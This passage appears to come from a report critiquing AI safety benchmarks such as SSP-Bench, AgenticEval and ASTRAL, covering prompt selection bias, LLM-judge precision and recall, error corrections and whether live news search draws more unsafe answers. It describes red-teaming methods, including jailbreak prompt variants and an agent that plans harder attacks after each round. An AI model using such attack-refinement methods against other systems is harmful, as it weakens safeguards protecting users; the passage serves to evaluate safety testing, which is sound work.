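Separability has the greatest weight, so the program strongly favors prompts that about half the models fail. This helps rank the models but raises the unsafe rate, as in other tests that select for difficulty.

Suppose a pool has 700 easy prompts that draw unsafe answers 4% of the time and 300 hard ones that do so 40% of the time. The unsafe rate for the whole pool is 14.8%. If a tester keeps 380 prompts, about the same share as SSP-Bench keeps, including all the hard ones, the rate rises to 32.4% even though the models, the subjects and the age of the material are unchanged.

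In the paper's main comparison, 14 models averaged 95.4% safe responses on the static tests and 82.0% on the new SSP-Bench prompts. Some of that gap comes from selecting hard prompts, and some from the different format and judges of the static tests. How much recent incidents contributed, if anything, can't be determined from the published figures, so the lower SSP-Bench scores are not evidence that models struggle with recent harms.

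Deniz and colleagues could have shown how much their final selection lowered the scores by reporting the average safety rate on random samples from the same pool. They drew such samples, but used them only to compare how well each set separated the models and how stable the rankings were. To isolate the effect of recent incidents, they would also need to run the whole procedure twice, for example once with incidents from before 2020 and once with incidents from the past year.

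They tested one part of the design by replacing the three small steering models with three stronger ones. The new panel refused 77% of the prompts, compared with 59% for the original panel, but the final rankings were nearly the same and the average refusal rate changed by only 0.1 points. The choice of steering panel therefore seems to matter little.

### Why the static and new rankings disagreed

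For some models, the static tests and the new prompts gave very different results:

| Model | Static tests: safe (rank of 14) | New prompts: safe (rank of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% (3) | 99.4% (1) |
| Phi-4 | 99.0% (2) | 86.7% (7) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% (5) | 69.9% (10) |
| Grok 4 | 97.0% (7) | 68.6% (11) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% (12) | 55.5% (13) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8% (10) | 51.7% (14) |
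| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6% (14) | 99.1% (3) |

Kendall's τ, the measure of agreement introduced earlier, comes from checking whether both rankings put each possible pair of models in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Gemini 3 Flash ranks above Qwen3.5-27B on the static tests but below it on the new prompts, so this pair is in the opposite order. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) ÷ 2. For the overall static score, the τ of −0.016 given earlier means that about 49% of pairs are in the same order, which is no better than chance. For refusal tests alone, τ is 0.670, with a 95% interval from 0.478 to 0.841, so the rankings clearly agree, but how strongly they agree is uncertain.

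Deniz and colleagues attribute the difference to two of the nine static tests, which check a model's output for offensive language. They call this *construct mixing*, because the overall score averages tests that measure different things. The Qwen3.5 models refused nearly all the new harmful prompts but scored only about 42% on one of the output tests. One score of 42% and eight that average 91% would be enough to produce the static result of 85.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Removing the output tests therefore probably explains the model's rise to 99.1%, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of the new prompts.

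It is less clear why a cautious model would fail an output test. Deniz and colleagues say that models that refuse give the classifiers little text to score, but a polite refusal contains nothing offensive and should pass. Without the scoring rules, it is hard to tell whether the low score reflects the model's behaviour or a fault in the test.

The near-zero correlation also depends heavily on the choice of models. The published scores for all 24 models give a τ of about −0.1. Five of these models are versions of Qwen3.5, and all five are at the bottom of the static ranking and near the top of the new one. Without them, τ rises to about 0.26. On ten models that another static test also covers, none of them from Qwen, the overall static score reached a τ of 0.467. The claim that static rankings are unrelated to new ones is therefore too strong, though the advice to report refusals separately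 is sound.

The paper also reports conflicting safety rates from its original judge without explaining why. In a second table, which checks the results against another judge, the original judge's rates for some models are much lower. Gemma-3-27B's rate is 13.5% instead of 85.5%, and GPT-4o's is 42.0% instead of 68.0%. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B change by only a few points, so the contrast between those two models still holds. But until Deniz and colleagues explain the difference, readers should be cautious about the exact rates and about comparisons that rely on Gemma.

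### Tests that change after every round

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenticEval*, combine policy documents with a web search. They gave their program the EU AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, and principles for financial firms from Singapore's monetary authority. Four agents, each with its own instructions, do the work:

- **The specialist** splits the document into small rules, then searches the web for real cases and writes examples of acceptable and unacceptable output for each rule.
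- **The generator** writes a group of tests for each rule: an open question, a jailbreak version, true/false and multiple-choice questions, and a question about an image.
- **The evaluator** judges the answers of the model under test.
- **The analyst** compares the model's successes with its failures and plans a harder attack, which the generator turns into the next round of tests.

After three rounds, GPT-5's share of safe answers under the EU AI Act had fallen from 72.50% to 36.36%. The model did not change, so the fall measures how much harder the tests became for it. The result is useful to a developer looking for weaknesses, but it would be a badly misleading estimate of how often GPT-5 breaks the law's principles in ordinary use.

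The last figure may also be imprecise. Wang and colleagues do not report the number of tests in each round, but 36.36% is 4 in 11, and no other fraction with a denominator under 1,000 rounds to it. The final round therefore probably had a multiple of 11 tests. The 95% margin of error would be about 14 points with 44 tests and 20 points with 22. Chance would still not normally produce a fall of 36 points, but the size of the fall would be uncertain.

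To find out how much the analyst contributed, Wang and colleagues removed it, and GPT-5 scored 48.60%. They describe this version as a static audit, but if it were only the first round, the score should have been close to 72.50%. Perhaps the generator still wrote three rounds of tests without the analyst's plans. In that case, about 24 points of the fall in GPT-5's score would have occurred without any learning from its failures, and the analyst would account for only the last 12.

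Removing the web search also made models look safer. This is some evidence that real cases lead to better tests, but the search step also produces the detailed examples of unacceptable output, so removing it makes the tests vaguer as well as less current.

The mix of question formats could also explain part of the fall. The first round includes true/false and multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model knows a rule. GPT-5 might identify the correct rule and still break it when a user asks for help. If the later rounds had more open questions, the score would fall even without better attacks. Separate scores for each format would remove this effect, just as separate scores for refusals helped explain the SSP-Bench results.

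One case that Wang and colleagues print in full shows how far a test can move from the law behind it. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The specialist turned this into a rule about manipulative content, with examples such as websites that make it hard to cancel a subscription. The generator then produced a request for a streaming service's sign-up and cancellation process that would maximise revenue. A later question was why businesses consider certain techniques effective, including cancellation in several steps. The marking instructions require the model to refuse to give a neutral analysis of the manipulative techniques.

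Many people would consider that analysis acceptable, and a consumer group might need it. The law also concerns systems that manipulate people and cause significant harm, while the test marks down an explanation of a common sales technique. Some of the "unsafe" answers in later rounds may therefore be reasonable responses to questions the law barely covers. Wang and colleagues accept that their rules are a technical interpretation and no substitute for legal advice.

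Other parts of Article 5 are even harder to test with prompts. One restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, which a chatbot does not do. A tester can ask the model to help design such a system, but the answer would not show whether anyone had broken the law.

Adapting the tests to each model also makes the models harder to compare. Deniz and colleagues make this criticism of AgenticEval, which they refer to by an earlier name. If the analyst happens to find a better attack on one model than on another, the first will look less safe even if both are equally vulnerable. A tester could reduce the problem by combining the final attacks developed for each model and testing every model on all of them.

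### Laws, incidents and news compared

One event can reach a test by all three routes. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them to save their vote for November. A generator with a news search could have used the story that week. In February, the US communications regulator declared AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, which was unusually quick. AgenticEval's specialist later found the case by web search and listed it as an example of unacceptable output. In 2026, *AIR-BENCH Live* added risks about fake media in elections.

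| Source | Delay | Coverage | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and official guidance | Usually months or years | Harms that governments have chosen to regulate | Text and date are easy to confirm, but applying a rule to a prompt takes legal judgement |
| Incident records | Until someone submits a report | Harms linked to AI, mainly those in English-language media | Entries are specific, but may be allegations |
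| News | Hours or days | Widest range, including harms without AI | Early reports are often incomplete or wrong |

Laws are the slowest source because legislators usually act after a harm has become well known. But they give testers a public reason to include a subject, and a company bound by a law needs to test that subject even if its models rarely fail. Laws also provide little detail. A clause against fraud can justify a category of tests, but it won't contain the name of the bank that criminals are impersonating this month.

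Incident records have that kind of detail, but their coverage is uneven. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the database it studied receives only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media, almost all from reports in English. The number of reports on an incident is also a poor guide to its importance, since it can depend on how much time one enthusiastic contributor had. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases miss harms that journalists never covered and contain too many cases involving large English-speaking companies. A test built on these databases could miss even a common scam if it mostly affects Bengali speakers.

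The records also differ in what they count. In May 2024, AIAAIC listed 905 incidents and the AI Incident Database 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). AIAAIC accepts harms and also controversies, such as a dispute about the material Adobe used to train an image generator. Testers can't derive a harmful prompt from a dispute like that. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database accepts "alleged" harms and near misses, and that the OECD's monitor has a separate category for hazards that could plausibly lead to an incident. Both of these records sometimes combine related events in one entry, according to the same paper, so 100 entries may not represent 100 independent events to build tests on.

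The main limit of incident collections as a source of fresh content is that they cover only harm involving AI. A new synthetic drug or a scam run entirely by phone may never appear in one, although a user could ask a chatbot for help with either. News reports and public health or police bulletins are more likely to mention them. On these subjects, a test based only on AI incidents or AI laws could be almost as outdated as BeaverTails was on fentanyl.

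## Judging whether an answer to a fresh prompt is unsafe

Every safety test needs a judge, but fresh prompts make the judge harder to check. With a static dataset, people can label a few thousand answers once, and testers can compare judges with those labels for years. A prompt written from this morning's news has no labelled answers, and labelling them by hand is slow. In the o3-mini test by Arrieta and colleagues, 5,589 of the 10,080 prompts apparently got past the input filter, and reading the answers at one a minute would take 93 hours. Live tests therefore mostly use a language model as the judge.

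### How ASTRAL's judge did on old answers

Ugarte and colleagues compared eight possible judges before choosing one for ASTRAL. They sent BeaverTails questions to GPT-3.5, labelled its answers by hand, and kept 353 safe and 353 unsafe ones. Each judge then labelled all 706 answers 20 times, because a language model can label the same text differently each time. GPT-3.5 had the highest accuracy, 0.93. LlamaGuard, a model built to detect unsafe content, reached only 0.66.

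Accuracy combines two kinds of error, which *precision* and *recall* separate. Precision is the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches. The paper's results table appears to have these two labels swapped. It gives LlamaGuard a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.36, but the printed counts give the reverse. On average, LlamaGuard flagged 127.25 of the unsafe answers and 9.15 of the safe ones:

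- Precision: 127.25 ÷ (127.25 + 9.15) = 93%
- Recall: 127.25 ÷ 353 = 36%

Here are the recomputed figures for five of the judges, counting an unsafe answer as missed if the judge gave no verdict:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Safe answers called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 90% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2 | 83% | 84% | 17.3% |
| LlamaGuard | 93% | 36% | 2.6% |

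LlamaGuard therefore erred by missing unsafe answers, not by raising false alarms. With LlamaGuard as the judge, a model could look almost three times safer than it is. One possible cause is LlamaGuard's fixed list of risks. Deniz and colleagues report that a later version, LlamaGuard 4, has no category for manipulation or harassment and so tends to label both as safe.

GPT-3.5 was a reasonable choice on this evidence, but the experiment was easy. All the answers came from GPT-3.5 itself, in response to old BeaverTails questions without ASTRAL's styles, persuasion techniques or news. GPT-3.5's verdicts were consistent across the 20 runs, but every run judged the same answers. With only 353 safe answers, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% to 4.6%.

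### Why "unsafe" verdicts are less reliable for safe models

Half the answers in the experiment were unsafe. In a real test the share is usually much smaller, so the judge has far more safe answers that it could wrongly flag as unsafe. The table below applies GPT-3.5's measured error rates to 10,000 answers. In the first case 13% are unsafe, close to the average the judge reported for the seven models in ASTRAL's full version. In the second case 1% are unsafe, which is closer to o3-mini's rate.

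| | 13% unsafe | 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 1,300 | 100 |
| Unsafe answers that the judge catches | 1,169 | 90 |
| Safe answers that the judge calls unsafe | 211 | 240 |
| Share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right | 85% | 27% |
| Unsafe rate the judge reports | 13.8% | 3.3% |

When 13% of answers are actually unsafe, the misses and false alarms almost cancel out, so the reported rate is about right. When only 1% are unsafe, the reported rate is more than three times the true one, and only about 27% of the "unsafe" verdicts are correct. That share could be anywhere from about 16% to 41%, because the false-alarm rate is uncertain.

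A judge that was accurate enough for an older model may therefore be too inaccurate for a safer one. If only 1% of answers were unsafe, GPT-3.5 could wrongly flag no more than about one safe answer in 600 and still have 85% of its "unsafe" verdicts be right. It wrongly flagged about one in 41.

### What the hand checks found

Arrieta and colleagues ran what amounts to a test of this calculation when they compared DeepSeek-R1 with o3-mini. They used the same 1,260 prompts and the same judge for both models, then read every answer that GPT-3.5 had called unsafe:

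| | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Answers not blocked by a filter | 1,260 | 695 |
| "Unsafe" verdicts | 161 | 20 |
| Confirmed by hand | 148 (92%) | 13 (65%) |
| False alarms as a share of safe answers | 1.2% | 1.0% |

GPT-3.5 raised false alarms at almost the same rate for both models, but its "unsafe" verdicts were much less reliable for o3-mini, which gave fewer unsafe answers. This matches the calculation, although 20 verdicts are too few to measure the 65% precisely.

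In the larger o3-mini test, Arrieta and colleagues confirmed 79 of 122 "unsafe" verdicts (also 65%). The judge could also return "unknown", and the researchers found that 8 of the 29 answers with this verdict (28%) were unsafe. Testers should therefore read these answers rather than count them as safe.

GPT-3.5 judged these answers more accurately than its earlier error rates would suggest. About 1.6% of the unblocked answers were confirmed as unsafe, and at that level the earlier rates imply that only 37% of its "unsafe" verdicts would be right. Its false-alarm rate here was about 0.8%, a third of the rate in the BeaverTails experiment, perhaps because o3-mini's refusals were plainer than GPT-3.5's.

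Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked unsafe answers, because nobody checked the ones that the judge labeled safe. Their check only removed false alarms, so the confirmed count is more likely to be too low than too high. If GPT-3.5 missed unsafe answers as rarely as it did in the BeaverTails experiment, it overlooked about 8 in the larger test. If it missed half of them, the true total would be 174 instead of the confirmed 87.

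Checking a sample would have narrowed this range. The judge called 5,438 unblocked answers safe. If the researchers had read 300 of these at random and found nothing unsafe, they could have been about 95% confident that the judge had missed no more than about 54 unsafe answers. Reading the sample would have taken about five hours.

The verdicts behind ASTRAL's original results had no hand check at all, so small differences between its unsafe counts need particular caution.

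### Correcting the rate with human labels

A tester who knows a judge's error rates can correct the reported unsafe rate without finding out which verdicts are wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the relationship, which in this report's terms is:

reported rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that dates from 1978:

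true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the 3.3% in the example above, this is (3.3 − 2.4) ÷ (89.9 − 2.4), or about 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from answers that people have labelled, and giving a margin of error with the result.

The labelled answers have to resemble the ones in the test. In the larger o3-mini test, GPT-3.5 classified 122 of 5,589 answers as unsafe, or 2.2%. With the error rates from the BeaverTails experiment, the formula gives a true rate of −0.3%, which is impossible. Those error rates came from another model's answers to older questions, and the false-alarm rate was evidently too high for o3-mini. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that testers can reuse error rates across models only if the judge makes errors at the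 same rates on each model's answers.

The same paper warns that the correction becomes unstable with a weak judge, because it then divides by a small number. An error of one percentage point in the reported rate changes the corrected rate by 1.1 points with GPT-3.5's measured rates and by 3 points with LlamaGuard's. The correction therefore can't make up for a poor judge unless the sample is very large.

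### Events that the judge doesn't know about

As ASTRAL's judge, GPT-3.5 had to assess answers about events that happened well after its 2021 training cutoff. The BeaverTails experiment doesn't measure how well it does this.

The best evidence on the problem comes from newer judges. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models on 194 English prompts about events and slang from after July 2024. People wrote the prompts so that judging their safety required knowing the new term or event. Adding a short explanation of it raised the judges' F1 score by an average of 0.06, or about 10%. With the explanations, some smaller models about matched GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Irrelevant explanations did little harm.

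Giving the judge background is therefore worthwhile, but a 10% gain from an average of around 0.6 still leaves many errors. The benefit also varied between models. One of OpenAI's open models gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. The benefit might be smaller still for an ordinary news prompt, since a judge can recognise a request for covert disinformation without having heard of the candidate. In the main experiment, the judges labelled prompts, not answers, but Alloula and colleagues report consistent results for both.

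A test generator that searches the web already retrieves the background information the judge needs. The tester could save the article each prompt is based on and give it to the judge along with the answer. ASTRAL's published procedure doesn't do this.

### A judge that sees only the answer

ASTRAL's judge doesn't receive the prompt either. The instructions that Ugarte and colleagues print contain the answer to be judged, one example of a safe answer and one of an unsafe answer. They also include the line "Do not evaluate if the information is correct."

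Judging an answer without its prompt may work well enough for bomb-making instructions, which look dangerous on their own. It works less well for many harms involving current events. Suppose a user asks for a false notice to keep people in a certain district from voting, and the model writes, "The polling station has moved to the library and closes at 5 p.m." A judge that sees only the notice has no reason to object. The prompt would reveal the purpose, and a news article could show that the notice is false, but ASTRAL's judge sees neither and is instructed to ignore whether an answer is false.

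Hiding the prompt from the judge could prevent it from marking a harmless answer as unsafe just because the question was alarming. Ugarte and colleagues did not compare judging with and without the prompt. The comparison would be easy, because ASTRAL saves every prompt and answer. A tester could run the judge again with the prompts included, then have people read the answers whose verdicts changed.

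### Political answers

Some disagreements about safety would remain even if the judge had all the facts. In one answer, o3-mini gave arguments in favour of civilians using firearms. Arrieta and colleagues note that this is not widely accepted in Spain, where they work, but is more acceptable in some other cultures. Three of the researchers discussed each borderline answer until they agreed on a label, which hides how much they disagreed at first. Publishing their separate labels from before the discussion would show which results depend on the checkers' politics.

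More than half of the confirmed unsafe answers in the January 2025 suite came from the politics category. Without it, the suite's confirmed unsafe rate falls from 0.87% to 0.44%. The judge flagged answers about Trump's pardons for the Capitol rioters on the grounds that they could "undermine the rule of law" or deepen polarisation. An answer that fairly presents the case for the pardons might well fit that description. Reporting political answers separately would let readers decide how much weight to give them.

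Writing a clear policy for the judge, for example that arguments for gun ownership are acceptable, may not settle such cases, because judges often fail to follow policies that conflict with their training. Alloula and colleagues gave their 13 judges altered definitions of safety, including one in which any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. On their multilingual prompts, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. With the ordinary definition, the judges were about as accurate as with no definition.

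The judges were more than twice as responsive when the instructions did not mention safety and asked them to sort prompts into "1" and "2" by the same rules. This suggests that they could apply the rules but fell back on what they had learned about safety in training when the instructions mentioned it. The altered definitions were more extreme than most real differences in policy, so a judge might follow a milder one more closely. A tester can run the judge on the same answers under two opposing policies. If the verdicts hardly change, the judge is not applying the policy.

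### Using two judges

A second judge can reveal how much an unsafe rate depends on the choice of judge. Deniz and colleagues had two models label the same answers to SSP-Bench: gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, their main judge, and LlamaGuard 4. These are some of the shares that each judge called safe:

| Model under test | Main judge | LlamaGuard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.1% | 99.4% |
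| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 86.3% |
| Average of 20 models | 75.1% | 96.0% |

The two judges ranked the models in much the same order (Kendall's τ was 0.865), but the main judge rated 58% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe and the other rated 7% unsafe. As discussed earlier, the main judge's rates here conflict with those elsewhere in the paper. Even with the higher safe rate of 68.0% for GPT-4o, which means 32% unsafe, the judges are 25 points apart. Deniz and colleagues conclude that the absolute scores depend on the judge but the rankings don't, which seems right for these two judges.

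People could review just the answers on which the judges disagree. For SSP-Bench, they would still have to read an average of at least 370 of the 1,768 answers per model. They would also miss errors that both judges make, and two models trained before the same event could easily make the same errors.

### What human agreement can establish

Researchers usually check a judge against people's labels, but people disagree too. For example, the two people who checked SSP-Bench's prompts agreed on 93.5% of a sample of 200 (kappa 0.85). In eight of the 13 disagreements, one person called the prompt borderline and the other unsafe. One such prompt asked for a phishing email as "security awareness training".

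If "borderline" and "unsafe" count as one label, agreement rises to 97.5%. Deniz and colleagues infer that at most about 2.5% of the prompts are mislabeled. That inference is too strong, because two people can make the same mistake, and with a sample of 200 the true rate of disagreement could be nearly 6%.

More importantly, the two people labelled only prompts. Their agreement is some evidence that most of the prompts are suitable for a safety test, but not that the judge labels answers correctly. In a study by Vidgen and colleagues, three people labelled answers, and all three agreed on 92% of the answers. The requests in that study were blunt and unrelated to the news, so agreement on answers about political news would probably be lower.

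### Labels tied to a source

For some harms, a tester can avoid most of these problems by deciding in advance what an unsafe answer would contain. In SSP-Bench's privacy test, Deniz and colleagues insert invented personal details into legal and medical documents, then try to get the model to reveal them. A simple program checks whether the details appear in the answer. Its results matched those of a language-model judge on 94.3% of answers. Exact matching misses details the model has reworded, so it works best in combination with the judge.

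NewsGuard's audits apply a similar idea to current events, since each prompt concerns a claim that people have already found to be false. The judge only has to decide whether the answer repeats the claim as true, which requires much less knowledge and political judgement than deciding whether the answer is "unsafe". ASTRAL could do the same for its misinformation prompts by saving the relevant article and having the generator record the false claim with each prompt.

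The method is less useful for requests about drugs or weapons. An article about a new drug can confirm that the drug exists and is dangerous, but it usually doesn't include the details that would make an answer harmful. For those subjects, a tester still needs an expert to read a sample of the answers, including some that the judge labeled safe.

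## Whether live search finds more unsafe answers

In November 2024, Ugarte and colleagues made the two comparisons needed to measure the value of ASTRAL's search step. They tested the whole tool against BeaverTails, a static dataset, and tested the tool with search against the same tool without it. ASTRAL clearly outperformed BeaverTails overall, but adding search changed the number of unsafe answers it found by less than half a percent.

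### ASTRAL against BeaverTails

Ugarte and colleagues tested three versions of ASTRAL. The first had only the store of old prompts. The second also had the worked examples of styles and persuasion techniques, and the third added web search. Each version wrote 1,260 prompts. For the static dataset, the researchers drew the same number of questions from BeaverTails, 90 at random from each of the 14 categories. They sent all four sets to seven models and counted the answers that GPT-3.5 classified as unsafe.

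On five of the models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Mistral and Llama 2), at least two versions of ASTRAL drew more than twice as many unsafe answers as BeaverTails. The advantage was much smaller on the other two models, where the best version drew 31% more unsafe answers from Vicuna and 22% more from Llama 3. The version with worked examples but no search drew 56 unsafe answers from Llama 3, slightly fewer than the 59 from BeaverTails.

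Most of the doublings are too large to be due to chance. On GPT-3.5, ASTRAL's best version drew 271 unsafe answers, so BeaverTails can have drawn at most 135. The result for Llama 3 is weaker. A 22% increase raises the count from 59 unsafe answers to 72, a difference of 1.0 percentage point with a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points. A gap of 13 answers could easily be due to chance, although Ugarte and colleagues say that two versions "significantly outperformed" the baseline on this model.

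ASTRAL's overall advantage has several possible causes other than current news:

- **Writing style.** Role-play was the most effective style on five of the seven models with search and on four without it. Prompts full of technical terms also did well. BeaverTails questions have no assigned style, and SORRY-Bench showed that rewording alone can move a model's score by tens of points.
- **Persuasion.** No persuasion technique stood out from the others in ASTRAL's results. But every cell of the grid includes one, so the comparison can't show how much persuasion adds over a plain request.
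- **Selected examples.** ASTRAL imitates 280 BeaverTails questions that had already drawn unsafe answers from GPT-3.5, while the baseline is a random sample of the same dataset.

The selected examples made the comparison uneven. If the researchers had sent the 280 stored questions back to GPT-3.5 without using a generator, nearly all of them might have drawn unsafe answers again. A fairer baseline would use other BeaverTails questions that had also drawn unsafe answers from GPT-3.5. If ASTRAL still drew more unsafe answers than that baseline from the six other models, more of its advantage could be attributed to its generator.

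The results give little support to the idea that contamination also contributed to ASTRAL's advantage, though developers may have trained newer models on BeaverTails. Of the two open models released in 2024, Mistral gave more than twice as many unsafe answers with ASTRAL, but Llama 3 had the smallest increase of all seven models.

Even without live search, ASTRAL found more unsafe answers than BeaverTails on every model except Llama 3, and its total advantage was similar.

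### What search added

The version with search drew 1,126 unsafe answers, and the version with worked examples but no search drew 1,121. Each total comes from 8,820 answers (1,260 prompts sent to each of the seven models), so the unsafe rates were 12.8% and 12.7%.

If all 8,820 answers in each set were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 87 unsafe answers, so the effect of search could be anywhere from 82 fewer to 92 more. The real range is wider, because a prompt that draws an unsafe answer from one model tends to draw one from others. The experiment is good evidence that search doesn't double the number of unsafe answers found, but it doesn't rule out a modest increase or decrease.

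In the abstract, however, Ugarte and colleagues write that their coverage grid combined with web browsing can guide the generator, "significantly increasing the number of unsafe LLM behaviors". This may be true in comparison with BeaverTails, but ASTRAL had nearly all of that advantage without browsing. If the comparison is with the version without search, the claim is wrong for the total. They summarize the result much better in the results section, where they write that the two versions "perform similarly".

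Ugarte and colleagues kept the sentence in the abstract of the version published in 2025 by IEEE, an engineering association. In their June 2025 tool description, they make a similar claim about web browsing when summarising the earlier experiments. Someone who reads only these summaries could reasonably conclude that the ablation had favoured search.

The totals are nearly equal, but the counts for individual models differ more. The paper gives some of these counts in its text, and others can be calculated from totals that Arrieta and colleagues later gave for all three versions combined. For example, GPT-3.5 gave 752 unsafe answers across the three versions, with 216 to the first version's prompts and 271 to the second's, which leaves 265 for the version with search.

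| Model | Stored prompts only | Plus worked examples | Plus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20 | 21 | 54 |
| GPT-4 | 54 to 58 | 49 to 53 | 59 |
| Llama 3 | 72 | 56 | 71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 216 | 271 | 265 |

Llama 2's unsafe answers rose from 21 to 54, an increase of 33. The total for all seven models rose by only 5, so the combined count for the other six must have fallen by 28.

Most of that drop in unsafe answers probably came from Mistral. With search, the six models together gave 28 fewer unsafe answers, even though Llama 3 gave 15 more, GPT-4 gave at least 6 more and Vicuna also gave more. GPT-3.5 gave only 6 fewer, so Mistral and GPT-4o together must have given at least 44 fewer. Ugarte and colleagues report that search had little effect on OpenAI's models, so GPT-4o can't account for much of that. Mistral gave 368 unsafe answers without search, so a drop of 44 would be about 12%.

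Search also had less effect than the worked examples on the most permissive models. Adding the examples produced 55 more unsafe answers from GPT-3.5 and 101 more from Mistral, but 16 fewer from Llama 3. Adding search then returned Llama 3 to almost exactly its original number of unsafe answers.

### Whether older models gain more

Ugarte and colleagues suggest that live search helps most when testing older models, because these were not trained for prompts about recent events. They point to Llama 2, released in July 2023, and the version of Vicuna they used, from October 2023. The versions of Mistral and Llama 3 they used are newer, from March and April 2024.

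| Model | Release | Change with search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | +33 |
| Vicuna | October 2023 | A gain |
| Mistral | March 2024 | Probably a large loss |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | +15 |

The oldest of the four models gained the most, but the newest still gained 27%, and the most obvious difference is between Mistral and Llama 3, which are almost the same age. GPT-3.5 also fits the explanation poorly, because its training data ends in September 2021 and search made no useful difference to its results.

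The researchers explain the OpenAI results separately, suggesting that OpenAI keeps improving its models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a form of training based on people's ratings of answers. However, Meta also used RLHF to train Llama 2, the model that gained the most from search, so RLHF itself can't be the reason. Regular updates might be the reason, but nobody has tested that.

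A more basic difficulty is that all four open models came out by April 2024, so news from November 2024 was new to all of them. A model's age would matter mainly for events that happened after the older models were released and before the newer ones were trained. Without a record of the articles behind each prompt, it is hard to tell how many prompts concerned such events.

A model's strictness fits the pattern somewhat better than its age. The three models in the first table that gave the fewest unsafe answers without search (Llama 2, GPT-4 and Llama 3) all gave more with it, while GPT-3.5 and Mistral, which gave many without search, gave fewer. This could be because building on news reports makes requests milder. A strict model that refuses a blunt request may answer a milder version, and the judge may still mark the answer unsafe. A permissive model would have answered the blunt request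 unsafely and may answer the milder one harmlessly. Vicuna is an exception, because it was permissive but still gave more unsafe answers with search. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because it rests on seven models and was chosen after the results were known.

The type of news could also matter. Unsafe answers about privacy rose clearly with search, and privacy became the category with the most unsafe answers from both Llama models. A later example suggests a possible reason. Arrieta and colleagues list as unsafe an answer to a question about how companies such as Meta have illegally tracked children. The answer has a real fault, since it repeats claims from a vaguely identified "Dr. Smith", but it mostly describes what a company is accused of and gives little help to anyone who wants to invade a child's privacy. If search turned many privacy prompts into questions about corporate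 misconduct, a strict model might answer them readily, and the count of unsafe answers would rise.

Judge errors complicate all of these explanations, because nobody checked the ablation's verdicts by hand. At GPT-3.5's false-alarm rate on BeaverTails answers, a judge would mark about 30 of 1,260 safe answers as unsafe, more than the 21 recorded for Llama 2 without search. At the lower rate later measured for o3-mini, it would mark about 10. So between half and all of the 21 could be false alarms, and the true increase on Llama 2 could be larger or smaller than 33. Reading the 75 flagged answers from the two versions would take little more than an hour.

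An independent test also suggests that the judge is less accurate than its developers found. Sorokin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails and obtained an F1 score of 0.76, while the counts from ASTRAL's experiment imply about 0.94. Part of the gap may come from the labels, since Sorokin's team used an existing dataset and ASTRAL's team labelled the answers themselves.

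Finally, Ugarte and colleagues repeated their judging experiment 20 times, but generated each set of 1,260 prompts for the ablation only once, because of the cost and because they considered the sets large enough. That is a reasonable number for most purposes, but a single run covers only a short period of news and perhaps a few dominant stories. A rise from 21 to 54 would be very unlikely by chance if the prompts were independent, but a few stories that Llama 2 happened to handle badly could also produce it. Another run a month later would help to distinguish a lasting effect from one caused by a particular set of articles.

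### The o3-mini test

For their o3-mini test in January 2025, the same researchers reused the three prompt sets from November and added the larger search-based set of 6,300 prompts. They started running the old sets on January 21 and ran the new one between January 24 and 29, so the model is unlikely to have changed much between the runs.

People checked the "unsafe" and "unknown" verdicts this time. The results of Arrieta and colleagues were as follows:

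| Version | Prompts | "Unsafe" verdicts | Confirmed unsafe answers | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts only | 1,260 | 19 | 8 | 0.63% |
| Plus worked examples | 1,260 | 10 | 9 | 0.71% |
| Plus search, November | 1,260 | 20 | 15 | 1.19% |
| Plus search, January | 6,300 | 73 | 55 | 0.87% |

The confirmed counts include a few answers that the judge had marked "unknown". On the judge's verdicts alone, the stored prompts looked almost twice as effective as the version with worked examples, 19 to 10, but after a check by hand they were slightly less effective. Search appeared to double the count from 10 to 20, but the confirmed rise was from 9 to 15. These numbers are small, but they are a good reason not to draw conclusions from a gap of five unchecked verdicts in the original ablation.

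The two-thirds rise in unsafe answers, from 9 to 15, is not statistically significant, although there could still be a real effect. If the two versions were equally effective, each of the 24 unsafe answers would be equally likely to come from either one, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 9 would occur about 31% of the time.

A larger test could settle the matter. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two unsafe rates, the usual approximation is:

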